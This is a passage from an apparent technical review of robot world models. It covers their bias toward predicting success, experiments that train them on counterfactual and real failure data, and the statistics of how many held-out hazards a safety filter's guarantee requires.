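A model can also look reliable because it generates poor videos. Wan 2.1 had the highest score for preserving failures but completed only 58 per cent of normal tasks. Two poor videos can differ for reasons unrelated to the altered action, and the judge would count that difference as a preserved failure. Yang and colleagues show a case where Wan 2.1 failed at the normal task, and they warn against treating its low bias as evidence of reliability. The strongest evidence of optimism therefore comes from models that perform normal tasks well, such as DreamDojo-GR1 and Kling.

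### Why a model might expect success

Yang and colleagues propose that the opening scene creates a strong expectation of success, and that the action provides only weak evidence against it. They write the model's prediction as a product:

$$p(\hat v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o, a)$$

The first factor measures how likely a video $\hat v$ is given only the opening picture $o$, and the second adjusts this for the action $a$. Suppose the model gives success a probability of 95 per cent from the scene alone, or odds of 19 to 1. If an early release favours failure by a factor of 4, the odds of success fall to 4.75 to 1, and the model still shows success 83 per cent of the time. Failure would become the more likely prediction only if the action favoured it by a factor of more than 19.

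Any such model can be written as a product of this kind using Bayes' rule, so the formula is not evidence that robot data make the first factor too strong and the second too weak. That claim is plausible, though, because every scene in a dataset of successes is paired with commands that work. A network can therefore predict how each recording ends without learning what other commands would have done. Networks trained on the same successes would probably all expect success, so disagreement within an ensemble might not reveal the problem.

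Results from training on GR-1 recordings partly support the explanation. After this training, DreamDojo 2B's task completion rose from 14 to 92 per cent, and its failure preservation fell from 49 to 23 per cent. The 14B version's completion rose just as sharply, but its preservation stayed at 13 per cent. The drop in the 2B model is also hard to interpret, because few of its videos showed success before this training.

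One example suggests that robot demonstrations are not the only cause of the bias. Given an instruction in which a robot tries and fails to lift a milk carton, Wan 2.2 generated a video of a clean lift. Yang and colleagues say the Wan models had no training data on robot manipulation. Any bias toward success must therefore have come from general video, though the model may instead have misunderstood the instruction. The bias also varies within a single model, since Happy Horse's video showed a clear failure in one altered case but did not reflect the alteration in another.

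Some of the same results could come from a poor model of falling rather than a bias toward predicting success. When people examined 90 videos of falling objects generated by DreamDojo 14B, they found that 60 per cent of the objects floated or failed to accelerate properly. If the robot's hand opens but the apple stays in the air, the apple may look much as it did in the original video, and the judge would record optimism. MiraBench cannot separate the two causes because it does not compare otherwise identical models trained on different proportions of failures.

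### Prophet's simulated failures

A version of Prophet fine-tuned on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a dataset of real robot manipulation, still generated the realistic failures described earlier, which might seem to contradict the preceding results. In examples from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, small changes to the commands led to missed grasps and contorted arm poses.

"Successful demonstrations only" describes just the BRIDGE fine-tuning. Prophet's earlier training used robot recordings from AgiBot, DROID, LIBERO and selected parts of Open-X. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* does not specify whether these recordings included failed attempts. Two of the Open-X parts are "play" data, in which a person moves the robot around freely, so some movements may not complete a task. The LIBERO version of Prophet also trained on runs generated by a robot policy. A policy of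 that type succeeded in about 80 per cent of LIBERO runs, so the extra data probably contained failures. Prophet is therefore not a clear case of a model predicting failures without having seen any.

Prophet's developers present its simulated failures as examples and do not report how often such predictions match real outcomes. They compared predictions with held-out recordings on image quality and on the direction and size of movement in the picture, but those averages do not show how often Prophet predicts failure when an action really fails. For LIBERO, they ran the same actions in Prophet and in the simulator, which supplied the correct success labels. They used the pairs to train a reward model that judges Prophet's videos, but did not report how often the two outcomes agreed.

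A model can generate plausible failures without predicting which actions cause them. Suppose a model receives 100 actions that fail and 100 that succeed, and generates a failure for 30 of each. Its output doesn't help identify the dangerous actions. Yet a test with only failing actions would show that it reproduces 30 per cent of failures, and its best examples could look excellent. The Prophet examples show that a model can generate some failures. MiraBench comes closer to testing whether a model generates them for the right actions, although it lacks confirmed outcomes.

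There is indirect evidence that Prophet's predictions depend usefully on the action. Its developers trained robot policies on trajectories generated by Prophet, and the policies' success rates on a real arm rose by 24 to 30 percentage points. This would be hard to explain if Prophet's predictions of success and failure were unrelated to the actions. In LIBERO, training in Prophet raised success from about 80 per cent to 84.5 per cent, while training in the true simulator raised it to 90 per cent. The developers attribute the smaller gain to errors in geometry and contact that build up over long predictions, and to errors in the reward model. An average improvement also does not show whether Prophet can predict failures that the policies seldom caused.

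The developers also tried training a reward model with simulated failures as labelled examples. They edited successful action sequences and generated videos of the resulting failures. The videos could look plausible, but they differed statistically from real failures, and the reward model learned to detect the style of the edited videos instead of whether the robot had completed the task. The developers abandoned the method for real-world tasks. A safety classifier trained on simulated accidents could fail in the same way, scoring well on other simulated accidents while missing real ones.

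## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of failure data

MiraBench measures optimism bias but does not test which training data would reduce it. Other researchers have trained the same model on different sets of failures and compared the results. In most of their experiments, a failure means a robot did not complete its task, which is often harmless. The results therefore matter for safety only if models learn to predict dangerous failures much as they learn to predict harmless ones.

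### One altered action at a time

Xu and colleagues built a training method called CureWM from MiraBench's six alterations. It works as follows:

1. Engineers take a recording of a success and divide it into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing.
2. They alter the commands from a chosen moment onwards, at several strengths, and leave all earlier commands unchanged.
3. They carry out each altered sequence from the original starting situation, in a simulator or on a robot, and record what happens.
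4. They add the failures, and the altered sequences that still succeeded, to the model's original data and train it further. The model's design and training objective stay the same.

A failure made this way is counterfactual because it shows what would have happened if the robot had acted differently in the same situation. Carrying out the sequences is essential because their outcomes are hard to guess. In 56 attempts at full strength, releasing the object early caused 40 failures, while opening the hand too soon while carrying it caused only five.

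The argument for the method starts with a dataset that contains one action for each situation. Let $x$ be a situation and $\pi(x)$ the only action recorded there. For any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the action, there is another that ignores it:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

Both make the same prediction for every recorded example, so the training data cannot favour one over the other.

Now suppose each situation comes with two actions, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50 per cent, which gives a logarithmic loss of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ per pair. If a predictor separates the two actions by $\Delta$ in log-odds, the loss can fall to

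$$2\ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}\right)$$

which is about 0.25 when $\Delta = 4$. Training now favours a model that pays attention to the action.

This does not prove that real networks ignore actions when their training data allow it. A network applies some of what it learns in one situation to others, so recordings of a gripper opening over a crate may help it predict what happens when the gripper opens in mid-air. Experiments are needed to show whether it learns enough.

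### What counterfactual failures changed

The main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a pretrained model that predicts future camera images and then a value, which should be high when success is near. Its original LIBERO data contained 2,000 recordings, 300 of them failures by a robot policy. Even so, the model predicted almost the same value for successful and failing actions.

CureWM added 242 counterfactual failures and 580 altered sequences that still succeeded, all from LIBERO's Goal tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting model with a baseline trained for just as long on the original data alone. The Goal test contained 484 failures and 1,196 altered sequences that succeeded.

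Each cell in the table shows the baseline first and CureWM second. Optimism is the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5, and false alarms are the share of successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less. The gap is the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action has a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

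| Tasks | Counterfactual training data | Optimism | Gap | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | 80% → 30% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | No | 64% → 48% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | No | 54% → 37% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | No | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The CureWM figures come from the best of four training runs. Optimism on Goal was 30, 38, 41 and 43 per cent in the four, so it typically fell from 80 to about 38 per cent. That drop is still much too large to be chance variation between runs.

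When the researchers compared successes and failures with the same kind and strength of alteration, the average AUROC still rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so CureWM did not simply learn that strong alterations fail. Familiar scenes may have helped, because only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original data. Optimism on those 53 fell from 28 to 11 per cent, but they came from just three demonstrations.

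The model's value estimates improved more than its predicted images. On the first 231 test failures, the share given a value above 0.5 fell from 73 to 28 per cent, while the share whose predicted images looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure fell only from 56 to 45 per cent. Of the 49 failures caused by a tilted wrist, CureWM gave 37 a low value but predicted images that looked more like the success for 40, so it must have done both in at least 28 cases. A safety filter that passed those images to a separate classifier would still miss the hazards.

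### Lower optimism can be mere pessimism

In the LIBERO-10 results, only 2.5 per cent of failing actions received a high value, but fewer than 1 per cent of successful actions did. These results are close to those of a model that gives every action a value of zero, which has no optimism but is useless for choosing a safe action.

The model's training target may be part of the reason. The target for a successful action shrinks by 1 per cent for each step remaining before success. Since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$, an action that leads to success more than 69 steps later has a target below 0.5 even if it is certain to work. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model still wouldn't be useful, because an AUROC of 0.49 means that its values rank successes and failures no better than guessing.

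On Goal, CureWM lowered the average value of failing actions from 0.60 to 0.30, but that of the corresponding successful actions only from 0.61 to 0.58. The false alarm rate still rose by seven percentage points, which is about 84 more false alarms among the 1,196 successes. About 59 of the 84 involved a tilted wrist, where the false alarm rate rose from 35 to 68 per cent because the model had partly learned to treat any tilted wrist as a failure.

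Xu and colleagues also deliberately made a model pessimistic by labelling every altered sequence as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the training failures, this reduced optimism to 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for CureWM. But the average value of successful actions there fell to 0.15, and on the Goal test the gap was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. Engineers who looked only at optimism on the training failures, without carrying out the actions, would have preferred the worse model.

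### Counterfactual failures against a policy's own failures

Engineers could also collect failures by letting a policy run until it makes mistakes, but a good policy takes many episodes to produce them. Xu and colleagues ran one for 8,000 episodes and obtained 238 failures (3 per cent), more than half of them on two tasks. By comparison, about 30 per cent of the altered sequences failed.

They then trained one model on 140 of the policy's failures and another on 140 counterfactual failures. Both models had the same successful examples, number of failures per task and training time.

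| Failures added | Optimism | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| The policy's own failures | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Counterfactual failures | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures reduced the model's optimism mainly by lowering its value estimates for all actions. Training on counterfactual failures lowered the estimates for failing actions and left those for successful actions almost unchanged, as expected from the argument about paired actions.

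But the test favoured the counterfactual failures, because every failure in it was made with the same six alterations. A model trained on the policy's own failures might be better at predicting that kind of failure, which is the kind it would meet in use. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures. Every policy failure ended when time ran out, so the recordings did not show when things had gone wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the kind of failure data can matter more than the amount, but it does not establish that paired actions alone caused the difference in results.

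The successful alterations may also reduce optimism, which was 43 to 49 per cent in two training runs without them and 30 to 43 per cent in the four full runs. Training on both a slightly loose grip that holds and a looser one that fails gives the model more information about where the boundary lies.

### Tasks and failure types left out of training

Spatial, Object and LIBERO-10 test whether what CureWM learned from counterfactual data transfers to other tasks. Its training data included the original recordings of these tasks, which show the scenes and ordinary movements, but no counterfactual data from them. Transfer was modest on Spatial and Object, where AUROC rose by about 0.11 and 0.12, to 0.63 and 0.59, with little change in false alarms. On these two, the model still ranked a failure and a success in the wrong order about four times in ten. On LIBERO-10 there was practically no transfer.

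Leaving a whole type of failure out of the counterfactual data tests extrapolation more directly. For each of five of the six alterations, Xu and colleagues trained two models without that alteration and tested them on the omitted failures. The last column of the table combines their two groups of test failures and shows the released model first, then the two new ones. The other columns show the baseline and CureWM when training included every type.

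| Alteration | AUROC, type included | False alarms, type included | Optimism, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 0.45 → 0.86 | 44% → 44% | 71% → 36%, 29% |
| Early release | 0.57 → 0.78 | 42% → 43% | 72% → 33%, 40% |
| Wrist tilt | 0.41 → 0.72 | 35% → 68% | 68% → 72%, 72% |
| Oscillation | 0.52 → 0.51 | 35% → 38% | 72% → 56%, 63% |
| Carry slip | 0.68 → 0.70 | 28% → 30% | 2 of 7 cases → 1, 1 |
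| Overshoot | 0.88 → 0.87 | 15% → 19% | Not tested |

Predictions about weak grips and early releases became much less optimistic even when the model had never trained on counterfactual examples of the failure being predicted. In both failures the hand stops holding the object, so a model trained on one may be interpolating when it predicts the other. Failures caused by a tilted wrist have a different mechanism, and predictions about them remained as optimistic as before.

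The small improvement for oscillation is doubtful. Even with 32 oscillation failures in its training data, CureWM could not distinguish them from successes, so the models trained without any may have become more pessimistic in general. Greater pessimism could also explain part of the improvement for the other types, because the experiment measured only optimism. The test was also easier than predicting a new failure in a new scene, because the models had trained on other alterations of some of the same demonstrations.

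Transfer was also weak between simulated household tasks in RoboCasa. Before extra training, the model's AUROC for detecting failures with drawers and doors was 0.63. Training on counterfactual grasping failures raised it only to 0.67. Adding examples with drawers and doors raised it to 0.84, but also increased the amount of data. Better failure prediction did not make the system a better controller. After the shorter training on grasping failures, its success at opening drawers fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

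For the robot experiment, Xu and colleagues adapted a video model called Ctrl-World to a Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They altered 40 scripted successes and ran 140 new sequences, of which 107 failed. On 30 failing sequences held out from training, the baseline's predicted ending looked more like the success than the failure in 27 cases, compared with 10 for CureWM. Three people watched videos for 15 of these sequences, and by majority vote they judged 8 successful before the extra training and none after CureWM.

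CureWM trained on 145 recordings and the baseline on 31, so some of the improvement could come from the additional data. Adding only the 24 altered sequences that succeeded did not reduce the baseline's optimistic bias, which suggests that the failures mattered. The benefit of training on failures also seems specific to the task. Training on cup failures did not help when the arm later had to pick up cubes, while training on cube failures helped slightly.

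### Predicting how an object moves when a grasp fails

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a model predicts what happens to the object, which a score for success or failure does not show. They took successful simulated grasps and shifted the hand, rotated it or changed when the gripper closed. This produced 62,125 recordings with 96 objects, in which the robot might push, tip or drop the object instead of lifting it. The simulator provides the true position of every point on the object, so they could calculate each prediction's error over 16 frames, or about one second.

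They first compared five pretrained models with a static image, which amounts to predicting that nothing moves. The static image had an average object error of 9.38 pixels. Three models did slightly better, the best by 10.4 per cent, and two did worse. The comparison slightly favours the static image, because the software that tracks objects in generated videos can add its own errors.

Cosmos3 Nano, the model studied most closely, predicted the gripper's movement much better than the static image did, with an error of 5.87 pixels against 9.47. Its error for objects was 9.07 pixels, nearly as large as the static image's. In the third of clips where objects moved furthest, its object error was larger than the static image's, at 12.05 pixels against 10.37. The model could follow the robot's commands but often predicted that the object would stay close to where it had started.

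The researchers then trained Cosmos3 Nano on 25,600 segments of the simulated data, 45 per cent of them related to failures. Their method, WorldReforge, also makes the model focus on the contact area and track points on the object's surface. Object error fell by 28.2 per cent, and by 35.0 per cent on nine objects not included in this training. Training on the same data with the ordinary objective reduced object error by 24.9 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the data.

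The model also became better at distinguishing the effects of different actions. For 100 pairs of recordings with the same first image but different actions, Zhao and colleagues measured the error in the predicted difference between the two outcomes. In their units, the error was 7.35 for the pretrained model, 6.06 for predicting no difference, and 4.17 for WorldReforge.

Two results suggest that the failures may not account for the whole improvement. For another model, DreamDojo, WorldReforge increased object error from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, although predictions of the gripper improved. For Cosmos3 Nano, error fell by 37 per cent on clips unrelated to failures but by only 21 per cent on clips related to them. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adapting to the simulator.

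Zhao and colleagues separated these effects by training Cosmos3 Nano on small datasets of equal size but different content. Some failures ended with the gripper at least partly closed without securing the object, and the rest ended with it still open. The table shows object error in pixels for each kind of test clip.

| Training data | Closed-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding |
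|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 |
| Successful holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

Training on successes alone greatly improved predictions of successful holding but slightly worsened predictions of closed-gripper failures. Exposure to the simulator was therefore not enough to improve predictions of these failures. Replacing half the successes with closed-gripper failures reduced the prediction error on those failures by 18 per cent and slightly worsened predictions of holding. On the platform, by contrast, removing all recorded falls made no clear difference, but the agent could rely on penalties for approaching the edge.

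Training on closed-gripper failures also improved the model's predictions of open-gripper failures more than training on open-gripper failures did. This may be because a hand that closes badly pushes and turns an object in more ways than an open one, so the recordings contain more of the physics needed to predict both kinds of failure. But the model was trained only once on each mixture, so small differences between mixtures may be due to chance.

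Leaving one kind of mistake out of the training data had surprisingly little effect. On clips where the hand was in the wrong position, object error was 5.39 pixels when training included no position mistakes and 5.58 when it included all three kinds. On clips with rotation mistakes, it was 7.03 either way. On clips where the hand closed at the wrong time, it was 5.61 without such examples in training and 5.78 with them. The datasets were all the same size, so those that left out one kind of mistake had more examples of the others.

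This result is compatible with CureWM's failure to transfer to wrist tilt because the two experiments test different predictions. Shifting the hand, rotating it and closing it at the wrong time can all push or turn an object, so a model that has learned about contact from one of these errors can reuse that knowledge for another. To predict whether a tilted hand will still complete the task, a model must know how much tilt is too much, and it may learn little about that from other mistakes. Both results suggest judging a dataset's coverage by how many physical mechanisms its failures involve, rather than by how many named failure types it includes.

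WorldReforge also made the predictions for real videos more similar, pixel by pixel, to the camera recordings. This is encouraging for transfer out of the simulator, but pixel similarity depends mostly on the background and the robot. The researchers did not measure object motion in the real videos.

### How many failures, and which ones

*FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of failed runs used in training and kept the rest of the training the same. The method adds a small correction module to a robot policy. The module learns where to intervene from the policy's own failed runs, and what to do instead from successful demonstrations. The experiments measured how often the policy completed four simulated tasks, so the results show how useful failures are for improving behaviour, not how well a model predicts unsafe states.

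| Failed runs per task | Tasks completed | Gain per additional failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.25% | – |
| 10 | 53.0% | 0.38 points |
| 30 | 58.5% | 0.28 points |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.10 points |

The first 30 failures brought most of the benefit. The benefit of the last increase in failure data is uncertain, because a difference of two percentage points over 400 test episodes could easily be chance. Returns would also diminish if the failures came from the same policy on the same task and increasingly repeated one another, so this pattern does not show that 50 examples are enough to cover rare failures.

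How engineers label failures also matters. Yu and colleagues trained a policy with a label on every step showing whether the run would end in success, and the completion rate fell from 49.5 per cent to 41 per cent. This method marks even the safe beginning of a failed run as a failure. Applying the failure label only from the moment when something visibly went wrong gave 46 per cent. FailPatch instead used these more precise labels to decide when to correct the policy, and reached 60.5 per cent.

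If only a few failures are available, those close to success may be the most useful. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by disturbing a simulator and by running half-trained policies, whose mistakes often look almost like successes until a grasp misses or the hand opens too soon. They first trained a latent world model on successes and failures. They then matched each successful segment with the most similar segment from near the moment of failure in the same task, and trained the model to place the two further apart in its latent space. Finally, they trained a robot policy using the distances the model computed between predicted states and successful ones.

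On 12 simulated two-armed tasks, the policy completed 85.7 per cent of attempts with matched pairs but only 78.3 per cent when each success was paired with a random failure from the same task. The latter was lower than the 80.1 per cent completed by a policy trained without the world model. Random pairs differ in layout and progress, so a model can separate them using those differences instead of the small error that caused the failure. Adding unpaired failures to the model's first stage of training raised completion from 82.4 to 83.0 per cent.

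Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's predicted latent states whether a run would fail, and tested it on runs it had not seen. Training the model on matched pairs raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85 close to the failure. In the first third of the task, the AUROC went from 0.63 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The training made safe and unsafe states easier to tell apart in the part of the task the pairs covered, but it gave no earlier warning. Early warning matters when a state becomes unrecoverable long before anything visibly fails.

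### Failures generated by a world model

Causing failures on purpose takes time and sometimes damages equipment, so engineers would like to generate them with a world model. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's movement from a recording of a real failure, inserts it into a successful recording with a different scene, and uses a world model to predict the result. For example, a movement that dropped a reel of electronic parts outside a bin can be used to generate a video of another reel falling onto a table.

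Researchers trained a world model on 66 real recordings of a task, 29 of them failures. The model generated 108 candidate videos from 27 recorded failures. An automated system and human reviewers selected 75 that showed a failure, of which 69 showed the intended kind. The researchers trained a failure detector with and without these videos and tested it on a separate session of real recordings. Adding the generated videos increased the number of failures detected from 28 to 33 out of 36 and reduced false alarms from 5 to 0 out of 41 successful recordings.

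This result is promising but preliminary, because the two detectors also differed in how many examples of normal operation they had trained on, and the researchers corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms. In a second experiment on three other tasks, the generated videos helped most with putting a can in a drawer, where the smaller of two detectors improved from 84 to 97 per cent accuracy. The same detector stayed at 58.5 per cent on placing a test tube in a rack.

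FailureGen mainly adds variety in appearance and layout. The generated failures were pickup misses, slips and dropped reels, all of which appeared in the real data. Santhosh and colleagues did not carry out the transferred movements in the new scenes, so a generated video may show a drop that would not really have happened. This may not matter for a detector that only has to recognise a drop on camera, but such a drop would be a wrong training example for a dynamics model that has to predict which actions cause drops.

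Two other methods try to correct the world model without recording the real outcomes of altered actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) changes recorded robot movements, generates videos of the results and scores them with a reward model trained on videos in which people had marked visible defects in the robot, the objects or their contact. After the world model was trained on these scores, the share of videos in which people found a defect in the interaction fell from 48 to 6 per cent. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) similarly rewards a model for following the commands and for physical plausibility, and the two rewards together worked better than either alone.

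These methods can add human knowledge that is missing from the world model, such as that a released cup should fall. If the world model generates a video of the cup hanging in the air, the reward model can give the video a low score, and the world model can learn from that score. But a loosely held cup might slip or stay in the grip, and a believable video of it staying would score well even if the real cup would have fallen.

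People could not correct the model about the weak floor panel, because a generated video of a safe crossing would look right to them too. Pushing a heavy weight onto the real panel would provide the missing example of a failure without putting the agent at risk.

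## Statistics: how many unsafe examples a safety claim needs

Engineers can use a recorded failure, such as a weight breaking through the floor panel, to train a safety system or to measure how often the system misses a hazard. These two uses can require very different amounts of data. Rahtz and colleagues needed no recorded falls to train agents that stayed on their platform, because people had penalised approaching the edge. But testing a claim that a filter misses at most 5 per cent of hazards requires examples of hazards, because safe recordings can't be used to measure the miss rate.

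A failure used to train a classifier is usually no longer useful for testing it. The classifier can memorise its training examples, so it may recognise all of them and still miss half of the new ones. A team with 100 recorded spills therefore has to decide how many to hold back for testing.

### Setting a threshold from held-out hazards

A classifier usually outputs a danger score, and engineers choose the score at which the filter starts to reject actions. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that the filter rarely accepts a hazard. Mootz and colleagues used it for their three filters in the maze:

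1. They trained the classifier and then left it unchanged.
2. They collected $n$ hazards that had played no part in training and recorded the classifier's score for each.
3. They sorted the scores and set the threshold at the $k$th lowest. Here $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of missing a hazard.
4. The filter rejected every action that scored at or above the threshold.

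Suppose there are 19 held-out hazards and $\delta$ is 5 per cent. Then $k = 1$, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. When a twentieth hazard arrives, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The filter accepts it only if its score is the lowest of all, which has a probability of 1 in 20. In general,

$$P(\text{accept a new hazard}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta$$

The method needs $k$ to be at least 1, so $\delta(n+1) \ge 1$, which gives

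$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

A 5 per cent limit therefore requires at least 19 held-out hazards, a 1 per cent limit at least 99, and a 0.1 per cent limit at least 999. These minimums do not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. With fewer hazards, the only way to guarantee the limit is to reject everything.

The limit is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the miss rate for a particular set can exceed it. With 19 hazards, the threshold misses more than 10 per cent of future hazards if all 19 scores lie above the lowest tenth of hazard scores, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about 14 per cent. Engineers who want to be 95 per cent confident that their own threshold meets the limit need about three times as many hazards.

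| Highest acceptable miss rate | Hazards needed for the average guarantee | Hazards needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any classifier, even one that outputs random numbers. With $\delta$ at 2 per cent, a filter using random scores would accept about 2 per cent of hazards, but also only about 2 per cent of safe actions. A poor classifier therefore leads to more false alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Mootz and colleagues measured these false alarms for several classifiers, including one given only the ball's position and speed, with no information about the block.

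| Highest acceptable miss rate | Safe actions rejected, ball's position and speed only | Safe actions rejected, existing latent state | Safe actions rejected, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 8% | 4% | 4% |

A better classifier thus makes little difference when engineers can tolerate many missed hazards and a large one when they cannot.

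### A warning system from 25 failures

When there are only a few unsafe examples, holding some back for calibration leaves even fewer for training. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same failures for both. Its system stores the state in which each failed quadcopter flight ended, and raises an alarm whenever the quadcopter comes within a distance $r$ of any stored state.

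The method sets $r$ using the distance from each stored failure to its nearest neighbour among the others. With $N$ failures and a permitted miss rate of $\epsilon$, $r$ is the $k$-th smallest of these distances, where $k$ is $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$ rounded up. With 25 failures and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, $r$ is the 21st smallest distance, and the region within $r$ of the stored failures provably contains, on average, at least 80 per cent of new ones. The lowest average miss rate that 25 failures can guarantee is $1/26$, or 3.8 per cent. Keeping ten of them for calibration alone would raise this to $1/11$, or 9.1 per cent.

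A refined version also subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state. This reduced false alarms and left the guarantee unchanged.

In the first simulated test, the quadcopter's controller had no information about four obstacles and collided in 52 per cent of flights. With 25 recorded collisions and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, the alarm ended 50 test flights without a collision. In a second test, the controller used camera images to steer through a gate. A researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Alarms built from 30 of these stopped flights and 100 safe flights stayed within the permitted miss rate on average.

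These results are good evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise danger from a few dozen failures in one room. However, an alarm counts as successful under the guarantee even if it sounds at the moment of failure. If the stored states are collisions, the alarm may sound too late for the quadcopter to stop. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure, but the person marking it then has to judge how much warning the quadcopter needs.

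They also connected the alarm to a backup controller that steers towards recorded safe flights. With a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, collisions fell from 52 to 14 per cent of 50 simulated flights. If every alarm had led to a rescue, the expected rate would have been at most $0.10 \times 0.52$, or about 5 per cent. Across 20 repetitions with new data, the collision rate was roughly at that level.

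### New hazards

The calibration proof assumes that the old hazards and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption holds if they are independent draws from the same source. But it fails if engineers calibrate on falls from the platform's edge and the agent then meets a weak floor panel, because the panel could not have been among the calibration examples.

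Suppose a share $q$ of the hazards in use are of a new kind and the filter misses all of them. Its overall miss rate can then be as high as

$$(1-q)\,\epsilon + q$$

With $\epsilon$ at 5 per cent, it takes only one new hazard in ten to raise this limit to 14.5 per cent.

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect by collecting all 25 failures from flights that started on one side of the room. As more test flights started on the other side, where the quadcopter hit different obstacles, the miss rate rose well above the permitted 5 per cent. When about six of the 25 failures came from the other side, the miss rate stayed close to 5 per cent for every mixture of starting positions, so six examples of a hazard were enough to make the system robust to changes in how common that hazard was.

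Even a familiar hazard can have a high miss rate if other hazards outnumber it, as happened with the block in the maze. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 2 per cent for the block alone, engineers would need at least 49 held-out block hazards and a separate threshold for them. The number of held-out examples needed therefore grows with the number of kinds of hazard engineers want to cover.

The system's own response can also change which hazards it meets. When Feldman and colleagues made the planner avoid the alarm region at all times, 32 per cent of flights still collided, compared with 14 per cent when the backup controller took over only after an alarm. The remaining collisions clustered at the corners of obstacles, outside the alarm region. Similarly, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so their guarantee does not yet cover the actions a planner proposes. Adaptive conformal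 inference, which Cao and Bansal used, can adjust to such changes during operation, but only by observing errors as they occur, and each missed hazard it observes may be an accident.

### Tests that find no failure

Before deployment, engineers often run the whole system many times and see no failure at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ per run, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

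$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 clean runs and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Feldman and colleagues aimed for a failure rate of 5 per cent and made 30 flights with a real quadcopter, but even 30 flights without a failure would only lower the limit to 9.5 per cent.

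The test runs must be independent and resemble the runs the system will make in use. Three hundred repetitions of the same movement in the same room are closer to one independent run than to 300. If engineers change the system after a failure, they need to start counting again, since the earlier runs tested a different system.

For very rare failures, the rule requires more testing than is practical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without one. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles, which would be too few even without an accident.

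Testing on hazards directly can save most of this effort. Suppose a hazard arises in one run in 1,000 and engineers want at most one accident in 100,000 runs. They would need 300,000 ordinary runs without an accident, of which about 300 would contain a hazard. If they instead stage 299 hazards and the system handles them all, they can conclude that it fails on at most 1 per cent of hazards, which gives the same accident rate. The saving depends on the staged hazards resembling natural ones and on a good estimate of how often hazards arise.

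### A guarantee without labelled failures

If engineers can write the safety rule as a formula, they can also try to bound the failure rate using a learned dynamics model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) did this without any labelled failures. Its rules were limits such as a maximum tilt for a pole or a minimum distance from an obstacle, so only the dynamics were uncertain.

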